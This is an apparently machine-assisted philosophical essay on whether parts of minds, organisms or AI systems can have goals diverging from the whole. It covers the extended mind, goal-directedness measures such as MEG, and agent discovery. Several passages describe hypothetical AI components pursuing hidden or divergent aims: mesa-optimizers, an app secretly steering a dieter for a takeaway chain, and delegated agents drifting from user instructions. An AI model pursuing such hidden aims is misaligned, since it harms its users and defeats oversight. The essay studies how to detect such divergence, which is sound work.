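# Can a part of a mind or machine have goals that diverge from the whole?

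## The question and the terms it needs

The parts of a mind, organism or machine do not always work for the good of the whole. A gene can spread through a species while harming the organisms that carry it, and a phone that someone relies on to remember her appointments can also steer her towards an advertiser's shop. Philosophers, biologists and artificial intelligence researchers all have reason to ask whether such a part has a goal of its own, different from the goal of the whole. This question contains two others that are easy to confuse: whether the thing really is a part, and whether it really has a goal.

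Both arise in a well-known case from the philosophy of mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook, where he writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he reads in the notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga, whose memory is sound, recalls the same address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the two cases match in everything that matters for explaining what Otto and Inga do. In their view, Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address. On this account, Otto's belief consists partly of marks on paper. The extended mind thesis is the claim that things outside the body can be literal parts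 of a person's mind.

In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), Clowes, Smart and Heersmink imagine an intruder who changes the museum's address in Otto's notebook to 43rd Street while Otto sleeps, so Otto goes there the next time he wants to see an exhibition. Their intruder is merely malicious. Suppose instead that he owns a café on 43rd Street, and that people who can't find the museum tend to stop there for lunch. Otto relies on the notebook as Inga relies on her memory, but it now brings the café a customer and keeps Otto from reaching the museum.

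If the notebook is only a tool, the café owner has deceived Otto, much as he might have done by turning a street sign. If it is part of Otto's mind, the owner has altered that mind directly, and a part of Otto works towards an end that Otto does not share. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe the "newly-installed information" after such tampering, and declined to give a categorical answer. They listed four features that make the original case clear. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook where it is relevant; he can get the information easily; he endorses it automatically when he finds it; and he consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, which is why it is there. The entry for 43rd Street has all of these except the past endorsement, and they thought it arguable whether that feature is necessary. They did not think that the mere possibility of tampering disqualifies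 a notebook, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain.

Automatic endorsement helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind, but it also lets the edit succeed. If Otto checked each address against a map, he would not end up in the café. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement as the main way that teams of humans and AI systems fail, and infers that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended". By contrast, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, object that work on AI safety treats the AI as an external agent for people to constrain, and propose modelling it as a component of a joint human and AI cognitive system. Theirs is a position paper with no new measurements, but if they are right about where the boundary lies, AI could raise the same problem as the café owner's edit on a much larger scale.

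### Terms

A *component*, or part, is something whose working helps make up the working of a larger system, rather than only affecting it from outside. A thermostat's sensor is a component of the heating system, but an open window that keeps triggering the sensor is an outside influence. Clowes and colleagues similarly distinguish constituting a mind from causally influencing it. Those who reject Otto's extended belief in favour of "embedded" cognition say that his notebook is only a causal influence, which helps him think while the thinking itself stays in his head.

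*Functional integration* is the degree to which the system relies on a component and the two adjust to each other. A user who has spent weeks learning an app is closely integrated with it, so a redesign that only moves the controls will make her worse at her task. For Clark and Chalmers, the sign of integration is that removing the external component lowers competence, as removing part of the brain would. Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019), in *AI Extenders*, use this sign to define a cognitive extender as an external element so coupled to a person's thinking that all of its benefit, or more than all, disappears when the element is absent. The loss is greater than the benefit when the person's unaided skill has atrophied, leaving her worse off without the tool than she was before she had it. They write *A* for the person, *E* for the extender and *A*[*E*] for the person as extended, and call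 the tool an AI extender when it runs on AI.

People often use three more terms, *function*, *goal* and *interest*, interchangeably. A component's function is what selection, training or a designer shaped it to do. The function of a heart, for example, is to pump blood. A goal is an outcome towards which a thing adjusts its behaviour when circumstances change. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen, and turns when the oxygen moves, has the goal of reaching it, though presumably no thought of doing so. An interest is what benefits a thing, whether or not the thing aims at it, so a child has an interest in being vaccinated even when she is trying to avoid it.

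Something can have a function without having a goal, and behaviour that has both may have a goal that differs from its function. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, takes from the biologist Ernst Mayr the point that structures such as antlers are not activities or processes. A stag's antlers therefore have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what their goal is. For behaviour with both, Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down over the course of a day. Their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can check with lamps. Wright took the function to be a steady supply of oxygen, but Okasha thinks selection more likely favoured the behaviour for some other advantage that varies with the light, such as avoiding predators. In a lake, following the light also helps the plankton avoid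 predators. Under a lamp it might not, but they would still follow the light.

Interests are hard to define because people disagree about what is good for someone. In *Hostile Scaffolding*, Timms and Spurrett hold that an agent's interests count even if the agent does not know about or appreciate them. Where the agent's overall interests are in dispute, they suggest identifying a local interest from the task. On the morning of the exhibition, for example, Otto's local interest is to reach the museum.

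Finally, a component *diverges* when it reliably promotes an outcome that the system's own goals oppose or do not include. The edited notebook diverges because it leads Otto to the café every time he sets out for the museum. Means to the system's goals count as included, so a kidney does not diverge by filtering blood, even if its owner never thinks about it. Outside interference alone does not make a component diverge. Clowes and colleagues describe an app that supplies facts about women's basketball, and whose manufacturer corrects a bug without telling anyone. If the extended mind thesis is true, the manufacturer has changed what the user believes, but in the direction she wanted.

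A tool that simply works badly is a different case. Timms and Spurrett mention a calendar that encourages mistaken inferences or takes more time than it saves. They use *hostile scaffolding* for external structure that changes the cognitive demands of a task in ways that harm the person doing it and benefit another agent. The calendar doesn't qualify because its faults benefit nobody else. Neither does a slide rule that may upset its user by reminding her of a cruel mathematics teacher.

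Divergence is broader than hostility, because what a component promotes may benefit a gene or raise a training score without benefiting any other person. But as with the intruder, something must explain the direction of the error. Clark and Chalmers also imagined a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. He could have written some other wrong number, whereas the intruder wrote 43rd because the café was there, and would have written 38th had it stood on 38th Street. Anyone following Otto or Twin Otto would see a man walking confidently to the wrong street, so a single wrong turn seldom reveals which kind of error caused it.

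A system has *unity of purpose* when all its parts contribute to one overall goal. The phrase is Okasha's. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), he argues that an organism can be treated as an agent only if it has this unity, meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to a single goal, the organism's fitness. Robert A. Wilson replied in a review of the book that unity is rarely all or nothing, in organisms or in people, and that our ordinary idea of a human agent allows for a good deal of disunity.

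### Three ways a part can serve other ends

Clowes and colleagues describe a person who goes on a diet while using an AI extender that has learned from her past behaviour. It keeps showing her takeaway offers and pictures of a chicken dish she has given up, and one evening a pizza arrives that she did not order. The extender, they write, "seems to have other plans". They give a fairly innocent explanation, which is that the system is working from an out-of-date picture of her and may adjust in time. With small additions to the story, however, the same offers and pizza could have three other explanations.

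The extender may carry out the goals of an outside agent who shaped it. Suppose a takeaway chain pays the developer to show its offers to people who are trying to resist them. The plan is then the chain's, and the user may not know about it because, as Clowes and colleagues warn, tools that are easy to use often obscure their makers' motivations. A part needs almost no abilities of its own to diverge in this way, since even Otto's notebook can do so through what is written in it.

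Or training may have fitted the extender to a local measure of success, one that scores the part's own results and leaves out how the whole is doing. Suppose the developers kept whichever versions of the software got the most taps on an offer. Versions that pestered dieters would do well by that measure, even though nobody had intended the pestering. Natural selection can work the same way. Wilson's review discusses Okasha's example of flowering plants in which genes in the mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies of the cell, make the plant male-sterile. Plants generally pass on their mitochondria through seed, not pollen, so such a gene loses nothing when the pollen fails and may leave more copies of itself if the plant makes more seed instead. Okasha is willing to call male sterility a goal of those genes but not of the plant, using "goal" in the as-if sense in which biologists speak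 of any product of selection as pursuing its own spread.

The remaining possibility is that the extender represents and pursues an aim of its own. It would represent an outcome, such as an order being placed, and choose actions by whether they led to it. A component with goals is a *subagent*. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of an agent that builds houses and hands part of the work to a subagent that cares only about stairs, whether or not they suit the house. The designer creates this subagent deliberately but gives it too narrow a goal. A subagent can also arise by accident, when a search through many candidate programs settles on one that itself searches for ways to achieve something. Such a program is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the search can select it as long as its objective matched the intended one in the cases examined. In the paper's example, the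 outer process is meant to produce pizza, but the inner one might enjoy kneading dough. These examples illustrate a possible problem and don't describe observed systems. Demski and Garrabrant call another of their examples, an agent whose belief-forming and decision-making halves are separate agents with their own goals, "not particularly realistic".

The three claims differ in strength. The claim that a part serves an outsider concerns the outsider's intentions and what the part does. The claim that a local measure shaped the part concerns its history, which may include no intention at all. The claim that the part pursues an aim of its own concerns how it works now, and is by far the most demanding. The claims are ordered by how much must be true of the part, not by how much harm it can do. Even a forged entry in a notebook could send someone to the wrong hospital.

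Evidence for one claim therefore does not establish another. Financial records showing the takeaway chain's payments would establish whom the extender serves, but not whether it represents anything. A training record would show that taps were the measure of success, but the software may produce taps through a fixed habit of showing pictures of chicken, which it would continue after the pictures stopped working. If it pursued orders as an aim, we would expect it to try something else. Okasha draws a related distinction in biology between behaviour that homes in on an endpoint, behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal, and the as-if goals of evolutionary explanation. He holds that each has its own standards for when talk of a goal is literally true.

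One part may fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a company that wants sales may train an extender on taps, and the training may in principle produce something that pursues taps as an aim. Each step in this example needs its own support.

### Three answers

One view is that only wholes have goals, so a part cannot have goals that diverge from the whole's. People who talk about a part's goal are then speaking loosely about its function, or about the goal of whoever shaped it. Someone who holds this view can agree that Otto's notebook serves the café owner, because the only goals in the story are Otto's and the owner's.

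On another view, anything with goals of its own is a partner or a parasite rather than a part. Hernández-Orallo and Vold come close to this view when they call an extender's lack of autonomy crucial to its being an extension "rather than a collaboration". The stair-building subagent would then be a contractor, however heavily the house-builder depended on it.

The last answer is that parts can have goals that diverge from those of the whole, and often do. Something is a part because of what its working contributes to the larger system, and it can contribute this while also promoting ends the system does not share. Demski and Garrabrant similarly warn that an agent made of parts may have adversaries inside it as well as in its environment.

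## When a part can be said to have a goal

A heart valve opens when the pressure behind it is higher than the pressure in front, and shuts when the difference reverses. Its function is to keep blood flowing one way, but it would be odd to call one-way flow its goal. If a surgeon implanted a valve backwards, it would block blood that should pass, and nothing in it would respond to the error. A thermostat does have a goal, because it compares a room's temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off until they match, whether the cold comes from frost or an open window.

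The thermostat's goal is a minimal one, though. If an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooler by mistake, it will turn the cooler on whenever the room is too cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat adjusts to changes in the room but not to changes in the effect of its switching, and in that respect it is no better than the valve. Much of the disagreement about whether parts can have goals is about how much adjustment a goal requires and whether it also requires a mind.

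### Homunculi

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a low requirement for having a goal. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) summarise his view in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as having beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do that. Someone playing chess against a computer can guess its next move by assuming that it is trying to win, without knowing anything about its program. Assuming that a heart valve is trying to do something doesn't improve our predictions, because the pressures on it already determine what it will do.

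This rule isn't limited to whole creatures. Dennett also took the stance towards the brain, ascribing ever simpler psychological capacities to it, as Balderas Rosas (2014) describes in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*. The resulting theory of mind, which William Lycan also defended, is called *homuncular functionalism*. Explanations that rely on a homunculus, a little person in the head, usually fail because a little person who can see raises the same questions as the whole person. Dennett and Lycan tried to avoid this regress by giving each homunculus a simpler capacity than the one it helps to explain.

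Otto, for example, can read a street sign. Suppose that one system in his brain finds the letters and another matches them to words. The letter-finder is made of simpler systems, each of which detects lines at one angle. Those systems are made of cells that fire when their combined input is strong enough. Each stage is less intelligent than the one it helps to explain ("stupider" is the word Figdor quotes in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*), and the cells need no intelligence at all.

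Homuncular functionalism freely assigns tasks to the parts of a mind, but it defines each task by what the part contributes to the whole. The letter-finder, for example, counts as a letter-finder because of what it adds to reading. The view therefore allows parts to have goals but gives no reason to think that those goals diverge from the goals of the whole. To show divergence, one would have to find a part that keeps promoting an outcome when that outcome no longer helps the whole.

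### The whole-creature objection

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker reject the more basic idea that a part of an animal could think or want anything. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they call this the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. The fallacy is to attribute to a part something that only makes sense when said of the whole. Saying that a clock's pulley keeps time, or that an aeroplane's engines fly, would be the same mistake. Timekeeping and flight are entirely mechanical, so the objection does not depend on minds being special.

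They argue that behavior entitles us to use psychological words. If a small girl sees the cat run under the sofa and goes over to look, we can say that she thinks the cat is there. No part of her brain can go over to look, or look puzzled when there is no cat. If nothing could count as a piece of cortex behaving thoughtfully, they argue, then the claim that it thinks is senseless rather than false. They accept that some verbs apply to parts of an animal, since a leg can hurt and a stomach can digest. But they list "wants" among the words that apply only to whole animals, which seems to rule out a part with goals of its own.

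Bennett and Hacker make the same complaint about research on patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained these patients' strange behaviour in experiments by saying that one hemisphere is ignorant of what the other can see. Bennett and Hacker accept that the severed connection and the hemispheres' different functions explain part of the behaviour, but they think calling a hemisphere ignorant adds nothing to this explanation.

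In his reply, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), Dennett agreed that brains do not have fully-fledged beliefs. But he thought it an empirical fact that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and he thought the likeness close enough to justify extending those words to them. He argued that a part of a young child's brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead, in much the same way that the child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor. Bennett and Hacker answered that the child meets some of the ordinary tests for believing this, since she can at least say that he is a doctor and point to him, while a part of her brain meets none. They wrote that brains sort of believe things only in the sense in which they are "sort of oceans", because they have waves. They also asked what could follow from such premises, and whether a sort of belief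 gives a part of the brain a reason to act or only a sort of reason.

Carrie Figdor is less apologetic than Dennett. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she defends Literalism, the view that scientists who write that neurons predict or fruit flies decide are using these verbs in the same sense as they do for people. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses, Figdor leaves open whether neurons do predict, and claims only that the word refers to the same kind of action in a neuron as in a child. In her own summary, *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she grants that we may learn about minds from the human case, but denies that this makes humans the standard. In the chapter on Bennett and Hacker, *The Nonsense View*, she argues that their criticism fails by their own standards, and that neuroscientists who know of it do not endorse it.

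Figdor's opponents can accept that "predict" is literally true of a neuron but insist that it means something else there, as "work" does in physics. Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, considers this the strongest rival to her own view, Literalism, but replies that its defenders must find a principled way to separate the two meanings without assuming that they differ. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Reply to Figdor*, thinks that Literalism itself begs the question of how far psychological words properly extend. Both sides can fairly make this charge, because scientific usage alone doesn't show whether scientists have discovered that a kind is broader than people thought or have stretched the meaning of a word.

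Whoever is right, a part can have a goal in the thin sense that it adjusts its behaviour towards an outcome. Saying this is more like saying that a stomach digests than that it is hungry. It implies no belief or feeling, and leaves open whether it would be wrong to thwart the part. It also meets the demand for behavioural grounds, since anyone can change the circumstances and watch what the part does. Bennett and Hacker could accept all this and still object to saying that the part *wants* the outcome. They think it a mistake to say that of a computer too, though not a mereological one. If a dieter's phone app really were part of her mind, saying that it wants something would presumably involve both mistakes.

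### Changing what actions do

The miswired thermostat suggests a way to distinguish goals from fixed responses. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently.

In an example of the procedure, a mouse stands on the middle one of three icy squares. It can step left or right, but it slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time. An experimenter first chooses the variables, which are the mouse's step, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. She then distinguishes each variable from the mechanism that sets it. For the step, the mechanism is the mouse's policy. For the final position, it is the slipperiness of the ice, and for whether the mouse gets the cheese, it is the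 odds of where the cheese lies.

Next she changes one mechanism at a time, holds the rest fixed, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn. At the start, stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time and stepping left 30%. If she moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap, and a mouse seeking cheese will start stepping left. It will also do this if she leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from its step.

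The experimenter still has to find out what the mouse is adapting for. She can make its position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese. If it then stops adapting to the ice, position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese. She can also prevent the step from having any effects. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it was adapting for the sake of those effects. The procedure marks the step as a decision and getting cheese as the utility, the quantity that the decision serves.

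A rock that happens to block a pipe fails this test because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails on its own, but it passes when taken together with the process of designing it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues judge most programs trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful actions) the same way. Once training has stopped, the program generally won't adapt to new consequences of its actions, but the training process would have produced a different program in a different environment. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

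Otto's edited notebook likewise fails the test on its own but passes together with the café owner, who chose the address to suit his café. The test is harder to apply to a part that can take in information about its situation while it runs. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can simply tell a person that an action has new consequences. If a program can use such information too, it may still pass the test after its training has ended.

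Some parts of a system qualify as agents on their own. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions using estimates from a *critic* of how much reward each action will bring. The procedure identifies two agents with different utilities in a simple version of this design. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the chosen action, while the critic's utility rises as its estimate gets closer to the actual reward. When Kenton and colleagues describe the same system with fewer variables, they find a single agent, with an incentive to influence the state of the world and the reward. The parts' goals differ from each other and from the whole's, but neither need diverge from the whole's, because making accurate estimates and acting on them are means to reward.

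The procedure can fail to separate agents whose goals coincide. Kenton and colleagues tried it on a model of a human and a robot with the same utility, and it assigned all their decisions to one agent. By the same logic, it would not identify a part as a separate agent if that part fully shared the system's goal. Their proof that the procedure is correct also assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, which few real mice or programs do.

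### Scoring a candidate goal

MacDermott and colleagues replace this yes-or-no verdict with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. Like Dennett, they start from prediction. Given a utility function *U*, which assigns each outcome a number according to how good it would be, MEG measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing *U* predicts what the system does.

Imperfect systems can pursue goals too, so the prediction has to allow for error. MacDermott and colleagues use *soft-optimal* policies, which choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. For a single choice of an action *d* in a situation *s*, such a policy has the form

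$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]\right)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]\right)}$$

where β says how strongly the policy favours actions with high expected utility. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes close to always choosing the best action. The score for a system whose actual policy is π, choosing among *n* actions, is

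$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

To calculate it, one finds the β that best predicts the system's choices, takes the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gave to those choices, and subtracts the same average for a uniform guess. If there are several decisions, one adds up their terms. The result is in *nats*, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms.

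In their example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal policy for getting cheese also puts 80% on that move, and it gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss would give them −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random would score zero. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect.

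An ordinary thermostat does very well on this measure. If we treat each switch as a choice between on and off, and let *U* reward keeping the room close to the set temperature, the thermostat always makes the better choice and scores 0.69. It scores this well because MEG measures behaviour in the conditions that actually occur, while Kenton and colleagues consider what would happen in other conditions.

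### Two goals that fit the same behaviour

A part's goal can diverge from the whole's even when all its behavior appears to serve the whole. Suppose the dieter's app recommends one of two dishes each day. She wants the healthier one, so her utility *U* is +1 for that dish and −1 for the other. A takeaway chain earns more from one of the dishes, and *U′* is +1 for the more profitable dish and −1 for the other. The app recommends the more profitable dish 90% of the time.

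For the first few months, the more profitable dish is always the healthier one. The best soft-optimal policy for *U′* puts 90% on that dish, with an average log probability of 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1, or about −0.33. Subtracting the −0.69 for a uniform guess gives about 0.37 nats. The calculation for *U* is identical, so no amount of data from these months would show whether the app was serving the dieter or the chain.

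Then the menu changes, and on half the days the more profitable dish is the less healthy one. The app still recommends the more profitable dish 90% of the time, so *U′* still scores 0.37. But it now recommends the healthier dish only 50% of the time overall: 90% on days when the goals agree and 10% on days when they conflict. No soft-optimal policy for *U* predicts these recommendations better than a coin toss, so *U* scores zero.

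With conflict on other shares of the days, the scores are as follows.

| Days on which the goals conflict | Healthier dish recommended | Score for *U* | Score for *U′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 89% | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.37 |
| All | 10% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

A difference between two goals can be detected only when they conflict, so it is hard to notice if conflicts are rare. If the goals conflict on 1% of days, the dieter has about four chances a year to notice, and on any of those days the app might make an exception, as it does 10% of the time. She would learn more by setting up conflicts than by waiting for them.

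In the last row, the app works against her every day, yet *U* scores as high as it did when the app seemed to help her. This is because β can be negative, in which case the policy makes worse actions more likely. MacDermott and colleagues note that a system that reliably minimises a utility can score as high as one that maximises it, since neither result is likely to happen by chance. For anyone who dislikes this, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse than chance. *U* would then score −0.37, and that version is probably better for detecting divergence.

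### What the tests leave open

In the dieter's case there were two candidate goals to compare, but someone who starts with none may find that too many fit the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues ran an experiment in a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, where the best policy is to reach a goal region while avoiding the cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true reward fell, because reaching the goal had become easier and so was weaker evidence of aiming at it. When their algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares fitted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

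It is hard to tell means from ends for a similar reason. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome, provided we consider every possible utility function over each. An app that can raise sales only by getting taps on an offer will therefore appear at least as goal-directed towards taps as towards sales. To find out which one is its goal, someone would have to break the link between taps and sales, as the experimenter did with the mouse's position and the cheese.

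Both methods also depend on which variables the investigator includes. If she records how healthy and tasty each dish is but not what the chain earns from it, she cannot test *U′*. At the other extreme, a system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for producing its own actions if she allows a wide enough range of utilities. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean she measured the wrong variables. Kenton and colleagues also accept that whether something is a decision or a utility depends on what else is in the model.

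Others take this dependence further. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on how one chooses its boundary, the causal variables, the standard for pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and could not be an objective feature of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept something close to that consequence. They doubt that anyone can settle, in general, whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, or whether it wants cheese now or would accept some later. In their view, a goal-directedness score shows how well a formal model fits a system and nothing more objective.

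Their list of finer and finer goals has no natural end, which makes it hard to name *the* goal of a part but is less of an obstacle to finding divergence. The dieter needs to know whether the app promotes health or profit when the two conflict, not whether it favours profitable dishes as such or only those of one chain. Once she has fixed the variables, the answer does not depend on her point of view.

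Failure is also ambiguous because a part may pursue a goal badly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one remedy, from Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is to measure what a system can do in controlled tasks and then compare its behaviour with the best it could manage given those abilities. The 2026 study also trained probes, which are small models that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered where an agent took itself and its goal to be, along with sequences of actions it was planning. Such evidence bears on whether a system represents an aim, which behaviour alone leaves open. But a probe can also be too coarse to tell one goal from a slightly more specific one, as Rajcic and Søgaard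 object.

### Goals inside a system

Recent work on attributing goals to a system's parts has to face a further ambiguity, since even a complete record of what the whole does is compatible with many different divisions into parts. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, in which more probable outcomes are the ones it favours. They combine subagents by multiplying their probabilities together, each raised to a power that gives its weight, and rescaling so that the total is one. For two subagents with equal weights,

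$$P(o) \propto \sqrt{P_1(o)\,P_2(o)}$$

This rule makes it easy to invent subagents. Take an app that recommends each of two dishes half the time. It might have no preference at all, or it might contain one subagent that puts 90% on the healthy dish and another that puts 90% on the profitable one, since the two also combine to half and half. More generally, one can pair any *P*₁ that rules nothing out with a *P*₂ proportional to *P*²/*P*₁ and recover the whole's distribution *P*.

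Lee and colleagues ask whether each subagent gains from the combination, judging outcomes by the logarithm of its own probabilities. Both of the app's imagined subagents lose, because each would get its preferred dish 90% of the time if it acted alone. Lee and colleagues prove that with only two possible outcomes, combining two different subagents always leaves at least one worse off, because the combined probability falls between theirs. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. They also prove that an agent can be divided into arbitrarily many distinct subagents, and that when an agent benefits from belonging to a group, its own subagents may not. These results establish which compositions are possible. Showing that a particular network contains a particular subagent would still require evidence from inside it or from interventions on its parts.

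Attributing a goal to a part seems easier when another part has assigned it that goal in writing. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) describes a system in which one AI agent breaks up a task and assigns a piece of it to a second. Anyone can read the assigned subgoal, but that doesn't show whether the second agent is pursuing it. The paper also points out that the original human instruction constrains each subgoal less as the chain of assignments grows, so a system can drift from what its user asked for without any single agent disobeying.

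*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes ordinary subsystems from those run by a sub-entity, though such a system can blur the distinction. An entity is free to set the goals of its own subsystems, even if choosing suitable ones is hard, but it cannot change a sub-entity's goals at will. A house-builder can reprogram a saw, but she has to persuade a carpenter, who may not be part of her at all.

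## When something counts as part of an agent, and whether its own goals exclude it

A carpenter who works for a house-builder is not part of her. One possible explanation is that he has goals of his own, such as getting home by six. If that is the reason, nothing with its own goals could be part of an agent. But he also owns his tools, decides how to make a joint, and could work for someone else next week, so another possible explanation is that he and the builder are too loosely connected. If that is the only reason, a helper with its own goals might be part of her if the connection were close enough. To choose between these explanations, we need an account of what makes one thing part of another.

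### Tests for being part of a mind

Clark and Chalmers began with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit them into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select it. They also found that players often press the button to check whether a shape will fit, not only to place it. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. If turning a shape with the implant is part of her thinking, they argued, so is turning it with the computer, because the only difference is that one happens inside her skull.

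Philosophers call the rule behind this argument the *parity principle*. If part of the world does something that we would readily call part of a cognitive process had it happened in the head, it is part of a cognitive process.

The principle makes location irrelevant but leaves open how close the connection has to be. For beliefs, Clark and Chalmers relied on four features of Otto's notebook: constant use, easy access, automatic endorsement and past endorsement. A guidebook that a tourist opens once lacks most of these. The connection can have gaps, since Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep. Clark and Chalmers also imagined Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory has only a weak link to the rest of her brain. They thought Lucy still believes the museum is on 53rd Street if she can easily retrieve the address, so a weak link doesn't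 count against the notebook either.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a more general test, *mutual manipulability*, for the parts of any mechanism. Something passes if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes it. The heart passes as part of the circulation because slowing the heart reduces blood flow, and making someone run speeds up the heart. Otto's notebook seems to pass too, because altering an entry changes where he walks, and giving him a trip to plan changes what he writes. But Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* that this way of analysing mechanisms has not settled the dispute over extended minds, because one can often describe the same device either as part of a process or as an outside cause that enables it.

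None of these tests depends on whose goals the resource serves. The parity principle compares what two processes do. Constant use and easy access concern the resource's availability, and automatic endorsement concerns the user's trust in it, whether or not that trust is deserved. The notebook also passes the mutual manipulability test whether Otto or the café owner wrote the entry for 43rd Street.

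Past endorsement comes closest to testing whose ends the notebook serves, since Otto must once have approved what is in it. But he could approve an entry without knowing who benefits from it. If the café owner had told him that the museum was on 43rd Street, Otto might have believed it and written it down himself. The notebook would then have all four features, and Otto would still end up at the café.

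Hernández-Orallo and Vold require an extender to benefit its user in some way, so a device that only harmed her would not qualify. A phone that reminds her of her appointments but also steers her towards an advertiser's shop would still qualify, because she would lose the reminders without it.

### Coupling and constitution

If these tests are right, a part of someone's mind can serve ends that she doesn't share. Many philosophers think the tests count too many things as parts of a mind. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa make fun of the tests with a riddle that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. They suggest Clark would answer that it was coupled to the mathematician.

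Adams and Aizawa use the name *coupling-constitution fallacy* for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. Even Clark (2006), in a reply, called the name useful. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle are coupled to it and make it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, Adams and Aizawa argue, someone could always keep a rock to hand, use it often and trust it completely without the rock becoming part of her memory.

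A defender can reply that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either, so the pencil's inability to think is no evidence that it isn't part of something that thinks. Unless the rock stores information that its owner retrieves and acts on, it doesn't do what a memory does, so the parity principle gives no reason to count it as one. In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, though they think the charge raises a good question about when cognition spreads across a closely coupled system.

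Adams and Aizawa want an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose that it must involve *non-derived content*, meaning content that doesn't come from social convention. The written word "museum" means what it does because English speakers use it that way. When Inga thinks of the museum, the meaning of her brain activity doesn't depend on any such convention. Adams and Aizawa add that brains process information differently from phones, DVD players and the other devices people use, and that these devices also differ from one another. They base these claims on current evidence, accept that new findings could overturn them, and admit that psychology has no established theory of what cognition is.

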